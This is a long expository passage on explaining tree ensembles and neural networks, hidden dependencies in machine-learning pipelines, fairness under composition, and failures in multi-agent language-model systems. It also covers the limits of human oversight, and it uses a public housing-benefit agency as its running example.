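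### Smaller trees, linear models and fewer trees

Bassan and colleagues show that an agency can't avoid this problem by using very small trees, at least in the worst case. All five tasks stay hard even with a fixed limit on the size of each tree, because the difficulty comes from combining the trees.

A construction that Chandra and colleagues use in a proof about glitches helps to explain why. It can start with a list of 100 requirements that each mention three facts, such as "the applicant is a student, or has no children, or rents privately". A tree of depth 3 can check one requirement and output 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. The outputs of 100 such trees, one for each requirement, can add up to 100 only if some combination of facts meets every requirement. Deciding whether one exists is a classic NP-complete problem, so a fast way to find the highest possible total would also solve that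 problem quickly.

Linear models, which many people consider the most readable, do even worse when combined. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For a single linear model, the first three tasks in the table take polynomial time. With two models, the first two tasks are already as hard as for a large ensemble, and with five, the third is too.

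The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem. Suppose five yes-or-no inputs are worth 31, 27, 18, 14 and 9 points. One model outputs yes if the total is at least 58, and the other if it is at most 58. Each model is trivial to read on its own. Both output yes only when the total is exactly 58, as with 31 and 27. Checking whether this can happen means looking for inputs that add up to one exact number, which is easy with five inputs and can be very hard with a hundred.

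Computing Shapley scores is formally hard even for one linear model, and so is counting. Both become manageable for a single model if its weights are small whole numbers, but not for an ensemble.

A tree ensemble is easier to explain when it has fewer trees. With three trees of 16 leaves each, a program has at most 4,096 combinations of leaves to consider, and with five trees about a million. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives the general limit for the related problem of checking whether small changes to an input can alter the decision. With K trees of at most n leaves each, an exact answer takes on the order of n^K steps, or fewer if there are very few variables. Bassan and colleagues prove that four of their five tasks take polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason. A program can still find a sufficient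 reason from which no value can be dropped, though a different one might be shorter.

Some researchers have concluded that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones if an agency wants computable explanations. This advice is less useful when a model needs many trees to be accurate, and *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) found that forests of ordinary trees may need hundreds or thousands to predict well. Deeper trees can also be harder to verify. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) found that verification often ran out of time on models of 100 deep trees trained on handwritten digits. An agency with a model of 200 trees is therefore unlikely to get down to five without losing accuracy, although it could choose a different kind of model designed for inspection.

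### What solvers can do with real models

These proofs show that no method is fast on every possible ensemble. A method may still be fast on most of the ensembles that people actually train. Boeing never ran into the worst case when it checked its hand-written rules, and checks of learned models may similarly avoid it.

The usual method starts with all the applicant's values fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a general-purpose solver looks for a combination of the free inputs that would change the decision. If it finds one, the program fixes that value again; otherwise the value stays free. In the example above, releasing the first value allows (0,1,0), which changes the decision, so that value must stay fixed. The second must also stay fixed, but the third can stay free. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out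 that the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Each check may be hard in theory, but solvers can rule out huge groups of combinations without trying each one individually.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, ran this method on boosted ensembles for 21 public datasets. The models had 50 trees per class, with a maximum depth of 3 or 4, and some had eleven classes and therefore 550 trees. The solver found a sufficient reason for every one of 3,755 predictions. Each took an average of 1.5 seconds on a laptop, with a median of 0.27 seconds. The median reason had eight values.

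Random forests also seem manageable. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) computes reasons that give ranges of values where possible, and no explanation for a forest of 100 trees took longer than 2.3 minutes. The restaurant worker's agency could therefore probably give her an exact reason for her score, even from a model of 200 trees.

The guarantee is sometimes stricter than she needs. A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Excluding impossible combinations can shorten the reason, but somebody has to tell the program which ones are impossible.

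Ignatiev and colleagues also gave the solver the harder task of listing all the closest changes that would alter each decision. It failed to finish within five minutes in 428 of the 3,755 cases. In each of the others, it found between 1 and 17,697 closest changes.

An auditor usually has questions about the whole model, and these take longer to answer. Chandra and colleagues searched for glitches in 15 models and allowed about 83 minutes for each search. When they searched one variable at a time, 24 of about 1,060 searches ran out of time, but the search for the largest glitch in the whole model ran out of time on five of the 15 models. They report that their tool can usually handle up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, although the problem is NP-complete for trees of depth 4 or more. With a different type of solver, every single-variable search failed in ten of the models.

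Each of the 15 models had at least one glitch. If nearly every model has glitches, an auditor learns little from proving that one exists. She needs to know how many kinds of applicants a glitch could affect, and counting them is the hardest task for the tools.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that estimates how many groups of inputs there are for which a small change in one chosen variable moves the output by more than a set margin. If the variable is age or nationality, this is close to a discrimination test. The benchmark had 3,194 cases, with models of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. The program aimed to get within 10% of the true count and had 30 minutes for each case. It solved 1,552 cases, more than twice as many as the next best tool. It solved fewer than half of the cases in which the model had more than 400 distinct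 conditions, and the housing model may have 3,000.

Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating a range instead of an exact figure. Their program finds a lower and an upper limit for the share of possible inputs that a fault affects, and the user can stop it at any time and use the limits found so far. This may well be enough for an auditor. If at most 0.1% of possible applications are affected, she can look at other things first, and if at least 5% are, she can object without the exact figure. But the share of actual applicants affected can differ greatly from the share of possible inputs, since real people are not spread evenly over every combination of income, rent and age.

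### What Shapley scores leave out

Many organisations explain individual predictions with Shapley scores, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to share out what a group of players has earned together. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the values in S are known. In other words, a program reveals the applicant's values one after another, notes how much the expected output changes when it reveals input i, and averages this over all possible orders.

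In the earlier example of an interaction, a model might give every applicant 40 points and add 20 for anyone who both works irregular hours and has recently moved. If half of all applicants work irregular hours, half have recently moved, and the two are unrelated, the average score is 45.

An applicant with both irregular hours and a move scores 60. If the program reveals her hours first, the expected score rises from 45 to 50. If it reveals them second, the score rises from 50 to 60. Irregular hours get a Shapley score of 7.5, the average of these two increases. The move also gets 7.5. Adding both Shapley scores to the average score of 45 gives 60.

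A second model gives everyone 30 points and adds 15 for irregular hours and 15 for a move, with no interaction. Its average is also 45, and the same applicant again gets 60 points and Shapley scores of 7.5 and 7.5. But if she hadn't moved, the first model would give her 40 points and the second 45. Nobody could tell from the Shapley scores which model the agency uses.

The result is stranger for an applicant with irregular hours who has not moved. The first model gives her 40 points, and it would have given her 40 with regular hours too. Her irregular hours still get a Shapley score of 2.5, because they raise the expected score when the program has not yet taken into account that she hasn't moved. If she saw this figure, she might reasonably think that steadier hours would have lowered her risk score. The figure is correct, but it is based on averages, and she would probably read it as advice.

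The scores also depend on assumptions about the population. Bassan and colleagues assume that inputs are independent, and some popular software for calculating the scores relies on the same assumption. That assumption is doubtful for housing claims, because people with unstable work may well move more often.

The hardness result for Shapley scores applies to the model's final class, such as "flag" or "don't flag". Shapley scores for a boosted model's raw total are easier to compute. The Shapley score of a sum is the sum of the Shapley scores, so a program can process each tree separately and add up the results. An agency can produce these figures quickly for a model of any ordinary size, which may be part of their appeal. A sufficient reason takes more computing but, unlike a Shapley score, guarantees something about the decision.

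### Neural networks

A neural network has no split conditions to list. In a common type, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is on when its total is positive, and each pattern of on and off units gives a different linear formula for the output. The networks that Ignatiev and colleagues tested had 24 such units between input and output, which allows up to 16,777,216 patterns. A program could in principle write these out as rules, but each rule would be a formula that may involve every input.

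Bassan and colleagues found no gap in difficulty between explaining one neural network and explaining an ensemble of them, because a program can quickly merge several networks into one. The explanation tasks are already hard for a single network. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for a neural network, the same level of difficulty as for a tree ensemble.

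Exact solvers can still handle small networks. Ignatiev and colleagues obtained a sufficient reason for all 3,755 predictions here too, usually in less than a second. But these networks had 273 to 1,121 adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions, and researchers who want to understand how those models work have turned to other tools. The reasons were also longer, with a median of 15 values compared with eight for the tree ensembles trained on the same data, so an applicant would have to read almost twice as much to learn what determined her result.

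## How dependencies between components hide failures

Even if the housing agency could explain every risk score exactly, it might not find out why the restaurant worker's payment stopped, because the score comes from one of four stages and her trouble began in the tax data. Learned models tend to be a small part of the systems around them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) suggests that machine learning may account for 5% or less of the code in a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out of the model.

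Technical debt is the extra work needed later because something was built quickly. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, argue that learned systems build up technical debt that is hard to see because it lies in the links between components. Compilers can list code dependencies, but similar tools for data were much rarer at the time. Sculley and colleagues draw on their own experience and don't count how often each problem occurs, so their paper is better evidence that these problems exist than that they are common.

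### One changed field

The tax authority in the housing example switched from monthly to yearly income figures, and the matching program began dividing them by twelve. Suppose nobody notices for a year, and the agency then retrains its risk model on that year's claims. The income difference has become a poorer sign of error, so the software gives it less weight and other inputs, such as a recent move, more. Applicants who have moved get higher scores, though nothing in their files has changed. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A reviewer who wants to know why movers score higher has no reason to look at the tax data.

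Now suppose staff do notice that seasonal workers score about 15 points too high. Repairing the matching program would need another department's approval, so an analyst instead trains a small second model that takes the risk score and lowers it by 15 points for seasonal workers. This works until the tax authority goes back to monthly figures, which makes the original score right again. The second model still subtracts 15 points, so a seasonal worker whose claim deserves a score of 80 gets 65, which is too low to trigger the hold.

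If someone later adds a third model to correct the second, the office has a correction cascade. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a system can reach a deadlock in which improving any one component makes the whole worse. They recommend either giving the original model the inputs it needs to distinguish the cases or building a separate model.

The risk program also writes its scores to a log file. A fraud team reads that file to decide whom to visit at home, but has never told the housing office. Sculley and colleagues call such a team an undeclared consumer. When a change to the program shifts the scores, it also changes who gets visited, and the people who approved the change don't know this. Access controls on the file would prevent this. Without them, engineers with a deadline use whatever data is easiest to get.

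The last mechanism, the feedback loop, can produce data that seem to confirm an error. Suppose there are 50 faulty claims among 1,000 seasonal workers and 50 among 1,000 other applicants. Because the seasonal workers' scores are inflated, caseworkers check 80% of their claims and 20% of the others. They find 40 faulty claims among the seasonal workers and 10 among the other applicants. If the agency treats unchecked claims as correct and trains the next model on these results, seasonal workers will appear to be four times as risky. Checking some claims at random would show that both groups have the same rate of faulty claims.

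Some feedback loops pass through events outside the agency. If the agency stops the restaurant worker's payment, she may lose her flat and have to move. In the earlier example, irregular hours add 20 points for anyone who has moved in the past year, so the hold may raise her next score. The agency may have no record linking the hold to the move.

One partial defence is to keep using a frozen copy of an input until somebody has checked the new version, though the copy goes stale and maintaining several versions costs money. Another is to remove inputs that barely help. Sculley and colleagues describe a shop that keeps both old and new product numbers in its model. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails because it still relied on them for some products. The shop could have found that the old numbers were unnecessary by leaving out one input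 at a time and measuring how much worse the model performed.

### Why good parts can make a bad whole

Suppose an application passes through ten steps, each correct 99% of the time, and a single wrong step makes the decision wrong. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Nearly one applicant in ten therefore gets a wrong decision, even though every step looks excellent on its own.

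The steps may not fail independently. If all ten fail on the same 1% of applicants, 99% of decisions are right, compared with 90% if no two fail on the same applicant. Shared faults make more decisions right overall, but they can concentrate the harm in one group. If seasonal workers make up 2% of applicants, a fault that affects 1% of applicants at every step could affect half of the seasonal workers and nobody else.

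Shared faults do more damage when one step is meant to catch another's mistakes. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of wrongful holds will together miss 1%. If both rely on the same tax figures, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second check adds nothing. The 99% figure may also be too optimistic, because a developer who tested each step only on correct inputs doesn't know how it behaves after an earlier step has failed.

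Improving one part of a system does not necessarily improve the whole. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested a system of the kind a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and other models use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. When they replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors, the score for detecting cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new model was better at short distances but worse at long ones, where most of the cars were.

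With the same type of detector, the score for pedestrians fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64. This was unexpected because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. The likely cause was that distant pedestrians in the training data now looked noisier, which made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the better distance model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20. Whether the better distance model helped therefore depended on how the detector had been trained.

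*MedForge-RSI* (2026) reports a more recent case in a system that detects fake medical images and revises its own instructions as it runs. In one round, the system accepted seven changes at once, each of them safe individually. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds did not restore the earlier balance.

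### Fair components in an unfair system

A system built from fair components isn't necessarily fair either. Dwork and Ilvento's *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) gives a numerical example that applies equally well to housing. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of approval. In group A, half the applicants have a 100% chance and the other half 50%, so the group average is also 75%. An auditor who compares the averages finds no difference.

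Now let each applicant apply to two housing associations that decide independently with these same chances. Someone in group B fails at both with a chance of 0.25 × 0.25, and so gets at least one approval with a chance of 93.75%. In group A, half the applicants are certain of approval and the other half have a chance of 75%, which gives an average of 87.5%. If applicants need both approvals, the same arithmetic puts group A ahead:

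| Requirement | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from one association | 75% | 75% |
| Approval from at least one of two | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Approval from both | 62.5% | 56.25% |

Whether the system favours A or B therefore depends on how somebody connected the decisions, which no test of a single association could reveal. Dwork and Ilvento treat the example as something of a technicality, since two chances bring all the individuals closer together. An agency could equalise the averages by giving everyone in group A the same chance, but would have to discard useful information about them.

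Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances. Suppose five independent checks can each stop a payment. Each check has a 10% chance of stopping one applicant's payment and a 20% chance of stopping a similar applicant's, and a gap of 10 percentage points is acceptable. The chance that at least one check stops the payment is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, for the first applicant and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, for the second. The overall gap is 26 points, even though each check is within the limit.

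Unrelated decisions can also interfere with each other when they compete. Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, and one is a new mother. An employer bids to show each of them its job advertisement 80% of the time. A seller of household goods always outbids the employer, and bids 75% of the time for the new mother and 25% for the other woman. The new mother therefore has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of seeing the job advertisement, while the other woman has a 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% chance. The employer treated them identically, and the seller may have had a fair reason to prefer the new mother as a customer.

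If the employer then notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general, it will mostly reach women without small children. The totals for men and women may be equal while mothers remain excluded, and the employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would show this. Dwork and Ilvento propose drawing lots for which advertiser gets the slot before either considers the person, which leaves some slots empty. With even odds, both women would see the job advertisement 40% of the time.

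These proofs show that unfair combinations exist but don't estimate how many there are, although Dwork and Ilvento cite studies of real advertising that found similar effects. Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair separately can form a fair system. An auditor who has tested only the parts therefore can't safely conclude whether the whole system is fair.

### Finding the component to blame

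One way to find the cause of a system's bad result is to repair each component in turn and check how the result changes. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) does this with a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the best one.

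Building better components would have taken months, so Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to imitate them. The workers corrected a component's output by hand, for example by deleting a kite from the detector's list and adding an umbrella. The researchers fed the corrected output back into the system, let the remaining components run, and asked workers to judge the new caption. They did this for 1,000 images:

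| What the workers corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the detector's list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the detector's list | 57.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to start, but correcting the reranker helped more. Correcting the activities made the system slightly worse. The difference was seven images in a thousand and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After the workers removed the computer from the list, the language model, which gave a low probability to a phrase about a teddy bear in glasses, produced a caption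 about a person that was less accurate than the original.

Sometimes no single component is responsible for a failure. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had suggested the word with a low score of 0.57, the language model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Any of the three components could have prevented the mistake.

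The full set of corrections cost $1,850, which a public agency could afford. But the method only works if people can read and correct the data that passes between components. Housing staff could correct a sample of income differences by hand and rerun the later stages, but they could not do this with risk scores, because nobody can tell from a file whether its score should be 64 or 71.

### When several firms own the parts

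Nushi and colleagues could inspect every component because they worked with the designers. But many agencies buy their components from firms that in turn buy from other firms. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes systems in which several organisations each run a part on their own computers and pass data to one another.

Suppose the vendor of the housing agency's risk model uses a cloud service to read scanned payslips, and that service misreads payslips with irregular hours. The agency inherits the fault but has no contract with the firm that could repair it, and may not even know the firm exists. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what an organisation can see its accountability horizon. An organisation generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms they deal with, but little beyond that.

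Knowledge of the system is split along the same lines. The cloud provider knows how it trained and tested the payslip reader, but not that anyone uses it to decide about rent. The agency knows what a wrong decision does to a tenant, but can't examine the training data. A risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no single organisation has both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper, adds that suppliers probably don't share what they know about risks, for commercial reasons. Some risks also arise only when the parts interact, so no single supplier can disclose them before the system is in use.

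The chain may differ from one case to the next. If a program sends only unclear payslips to a second service, the agency can't tell in advance which firms will take part in a decision. Contracts with direct suppliers help only with the nearest links, as do rules that make providers ask what their customers intend to do. Tracking the data from firm to firm would reach further, if the firms agreed to it.

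Cobbe and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how far organisations can see. There is still little evidence on this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between the organisations involved.

### Failures between language-model agents

Some newer systems consist of several agents, each a language model with a role, instructions and often tools such as a web browser. One agent might gather an applicant's documents, another compare them with the rules, and a third check the result. The agents exchange messages in ordinary language, so a reviewer can read everything that passes between them and understand it more easily than a risk score. Even so, when the system fails, it is hard to tell what went wrong.

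According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the first large empirical study of failures in multi-agent LLM systems was *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues. They examined more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks and labelled the failures using a language model whose judgements they had validated. They grouped 14 types of failure under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* points out that a developer can't tell from a system's specification which of the 14 types is most likely to occur.

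Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems and looked for the decisive error in each, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. This is a convention, and the earliest mistake may not be the easiest to prevent. In the housing example, the decisive error under this convention would be the division by twelve, even if a better hold rule would have protected more people.

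Three experts together spent about 84 hours going through the logs, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One, a carefully hand-built system, no method found the right step in more than 8.77% of cases. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better, but the experts' doubts suggest that some failures have no clear answer.

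Some failures between agents are mundane. *MASLab* (2025) examined a method in which a language model has to list, in a fixed format, the agents to recruit. Depending on the test, between about 22% and 57% of the method's errors came from output in the wrong format, which kept the system from producing an answer. Ordinary software could easily detect these failures.

Agreement on a wrong answer is harder to detect because it looks like success from outside. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 debates in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds and ended up wrong. A language model summarised each debate and proposed labels for what went wrong, sometimes several per debate, with evidence from the transcript. To check the labels, three people independently annotated each of 200 debates. They first described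 the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of the detailed labels.

The researchers also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, without telling the labelling model how any of them had ended. Even among these, 91.2% contained at least one error. The table shows how common each type was:

| Type of error | Debates that succeeded | Debates that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
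| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Errors that an agent can make alone, in reasoning or in using evidence, were equally common in both groups. The difference came from how the agents interacted. Many failures emerged in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Typically the agents settled on an answer too early or dropped a correct minority answer. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, since a debate that recovers from its mistakes will usually end correctly. But that doesn't explain why reasoning errors were equally common in both groups.

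Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often. Teams whose agents all used the same model communicated more smoothly but recovered less well, possibly because the agents missed the same errors, as two checks that rely on the same tax figures would. Letting agents look up evidence helped far more than adding agents, and cut failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Pitre and colleagues used fairly small open models, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current ones.

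An agency may not need several agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites work from 2026 in which a single agent with the same tools and documents often did as well as a group, at much lower cost.

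## How much a human reviewer can follow

The housing office relies on the final caseworker to catch errors from earlier stages. She has to predict how the risk model will score an application, notice when the score is wrong, and correct it. She may be able to do one of these but not the others. For example, she may know that the model gives seasonal workers high scores and still not notice that one such score comes from an incorrect tax figure. Or she may notice that a score looks odd but let it stand because she can't tell what it should be or would need a supervisor's signature to change it. Some evidence even suggests that information that helps people predict a model can make them worse at catching its mistakes.

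### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not adjust them later to fit the results. Participants estimated, with a model's help, what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for.

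Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and the same estimate from the model. Only the description of the model varied. Some participants read that it used two of the facts and others that it used all eight. Some saw its formula and others only its result. In the instructions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave participants, the two-input formula was:

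price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet therefore came to $840,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's estimate, saw the real estimate, and then gave their own. A control group had no model. These are the average results for the ten new apartments with ordinary layouts:

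| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's estimate | Gap between their own estimate and the model's | Error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
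| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short formula helped people predict the model. Their guesses were 36% closer than those of people who knew the two inputs but not the formula. The people who saw the long formula made the worst guesses of any group.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the result of the eight-input model. The researchers had expected people to follow a model more closely if they understood it, which would have improved people's estimates because the model was more accurate than they were. Participants made much better estimates with any version of the model than with none, and they would have done better still by copying it.

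The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a bad estimate. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size, so it values this one at about $1.5 million. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no real price, but they were confident that the estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the estimate than those who could not, even though seeing it could have helped them spot the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

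The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had a model made larger errors on this apartment than people who had none, and those who could see the model's formula did worse than those who couldn't. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results. The researchers suspect that participants started from the model's figure and didn't adjust it enough.

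These measurements combine noticing an error with correcting it, so a participant who thought $1.5 million was absurd but didn't know what to put instead would look much like one who had noticed nothing.

### Too much on the screen

In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments, then saw the model and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

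Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two possible reasons. One was information overload, since people with a formula and its numbers on the screen might overlook the three bathrooms. The other was anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's estimate. Those who knew the short formula had guessed well, so the figure in front of them was much too high. In the third experiment, participants were looking at their own first estimate instead.

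The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and therefore that anchor. Half the participants saw a message in red about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who didn't. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the averages without the message were $1.03 million and $0.92 million. The message lowered them to $0.89 million and $0.84 million, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance.

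The anchor can't be the whole explanation, since the formula still did harm without it. The message's effect is consistent with overload but doesn't prove it, because pointing out the oddity would help anyone who had missed it for any reason. The researchers also did not record what participants were looking at or thinking.

A housing office could copy both remedies by asking caseworkers for their own view of a claim before showing them the score and by flagging unusual files. But flagging works only if a person or program can identify what is unusual, and after the change in the tax data, each seasonal worker's file might look ordinary.

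An independent first opinion may also be hard to get. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's, but they had already seen the model used on earlier apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people with the short formula gave first estimates closer to the model's, probably because they had absorbed the formula. A caseworker who uses a simple model every day for a year might come to judge claims by its formula.

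### What makes a set of rules slow to read

Most of the housing office's logic is in rules rather than a formula. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which features of a rule set make it hard to use. They invented aliens with particular tastes in food and reactions to medicine, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants got a short set of rules, such as which foods an alien wants when it is raining and the alien is grumpy, and answered three kinds of question:

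- What would the system recommend in this case?
- Does this recommendation agree with the rules?
- Would the answer change if one fact about the case changed?

The researchers recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take an unusually long break. They varied the number of lines (two, five or ten), the length of each result, how often a condition appeared, and the number of new concepts (one, three or five). A new concept is a named combination of conditions that other rules then use.

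Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed to answer correctly, each extra term in a result added about two, and each new concept about six. Going from two lines to ten added roughly nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added 24. Repeating a condition made no significant difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time instead of giving it a name. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

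The housing office's rules are full of such concepts. Some rules define names like "irregular income" and "the file needs a review", and other rules use them. The long chains that take a computer many steps to check are therefore probably slow for people too. Measuring audit load only by counting conditions would miss this. If the figure of one second per line held for 800 rules, a caseworker would need over 13 minutes per application just to find the ones that apply. The real time would probably be longer, since nobody in the experiment had to search more than ten lines and a few definitions.

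None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy, but the study excluded people who couldn't do the practice questions. Lage and colleagues had also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they think the extra difficulty showed up as extra time. A caseworker with a daily quota can't always take longer over a difficult file, and may make mistakes instead.

People did make more mistakes when asked whether changing one fact would change the answer, and they generally took longer to answer these questions than to give a recommendation. Yet the restaurant worker would most want to know whether steadier hours would have saved her payment, which is a question of this kind.

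Lage and colleagues describe three studies that compared ways of presenting the same kind of logic. In one, on credit scoring, people were more accurate with decision tables than with other formats. In another, on games, people preferred trees to tables. In the third, people were faster and more accurate with independent rules than with an ordered list. The ONCOCIN team's specialists had preferred tables. No single format seems best for every task, so an agency would have to try several with its own staff.

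### Green's case against oversight policies

Many governments let an agency use an algorithm only if a person supervises it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. One is that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Green reviews research on overrides, explanations and training, and concludes that none of them makes people dependable judges of an algorithm's mistakes.

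The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that relying on ineffective supervision makes an unsound algorithm look acceptable. The housing office might hesitate to let a poor model stop people's rent on its own, but use it anyway if a caseworker signs every decision. If she approves nearly everything, applicants are no safer than they would be without her review, but the agency and the vendor can both cite her signature. Green argues that such policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm.

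Green would replace them with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for this decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Then the public must review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency can adopt the system. Like Kroll, Green moves the main responsibility from the person who handles the case to the people who decided to use the system.

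The argument is strongest where an agency has no evidence that its caseworkers catch errors. The agency could get this evidence fairly easily by planting known errors among their files and counting how many they find. The public review is harder to assess. Citizens may be able to judge whether an algorithm should decide about rent, but they will depend on experts to tell them whether the agency's test was sound.

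### Who gets the blame

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible for what a learning machine does. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points to a different danger, that the blame falls on whoever is closest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

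One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, which made the accident much worse. But they had no direct reading of the water level that mattered and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Newspapers nevertheless reported that human error was the main cause.

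A caseworker who stops a payment because her screen shows the wrong income difference would be in a similar position. Her name is on the letter, and the people who changed the tax data have never heard of the applicant.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the plane stalled. The pilots, two of whom had flown mostly on highly automated aircraft, could in theory have corrected the stall easily but did not, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Elish cites research showing that people lose skills when automation takes over and are bad at stepping in at the last moment. Benefit decisions allow more time, but a caseworker who has spent years confirming recommendations may be out of practice at assessing claims herself.

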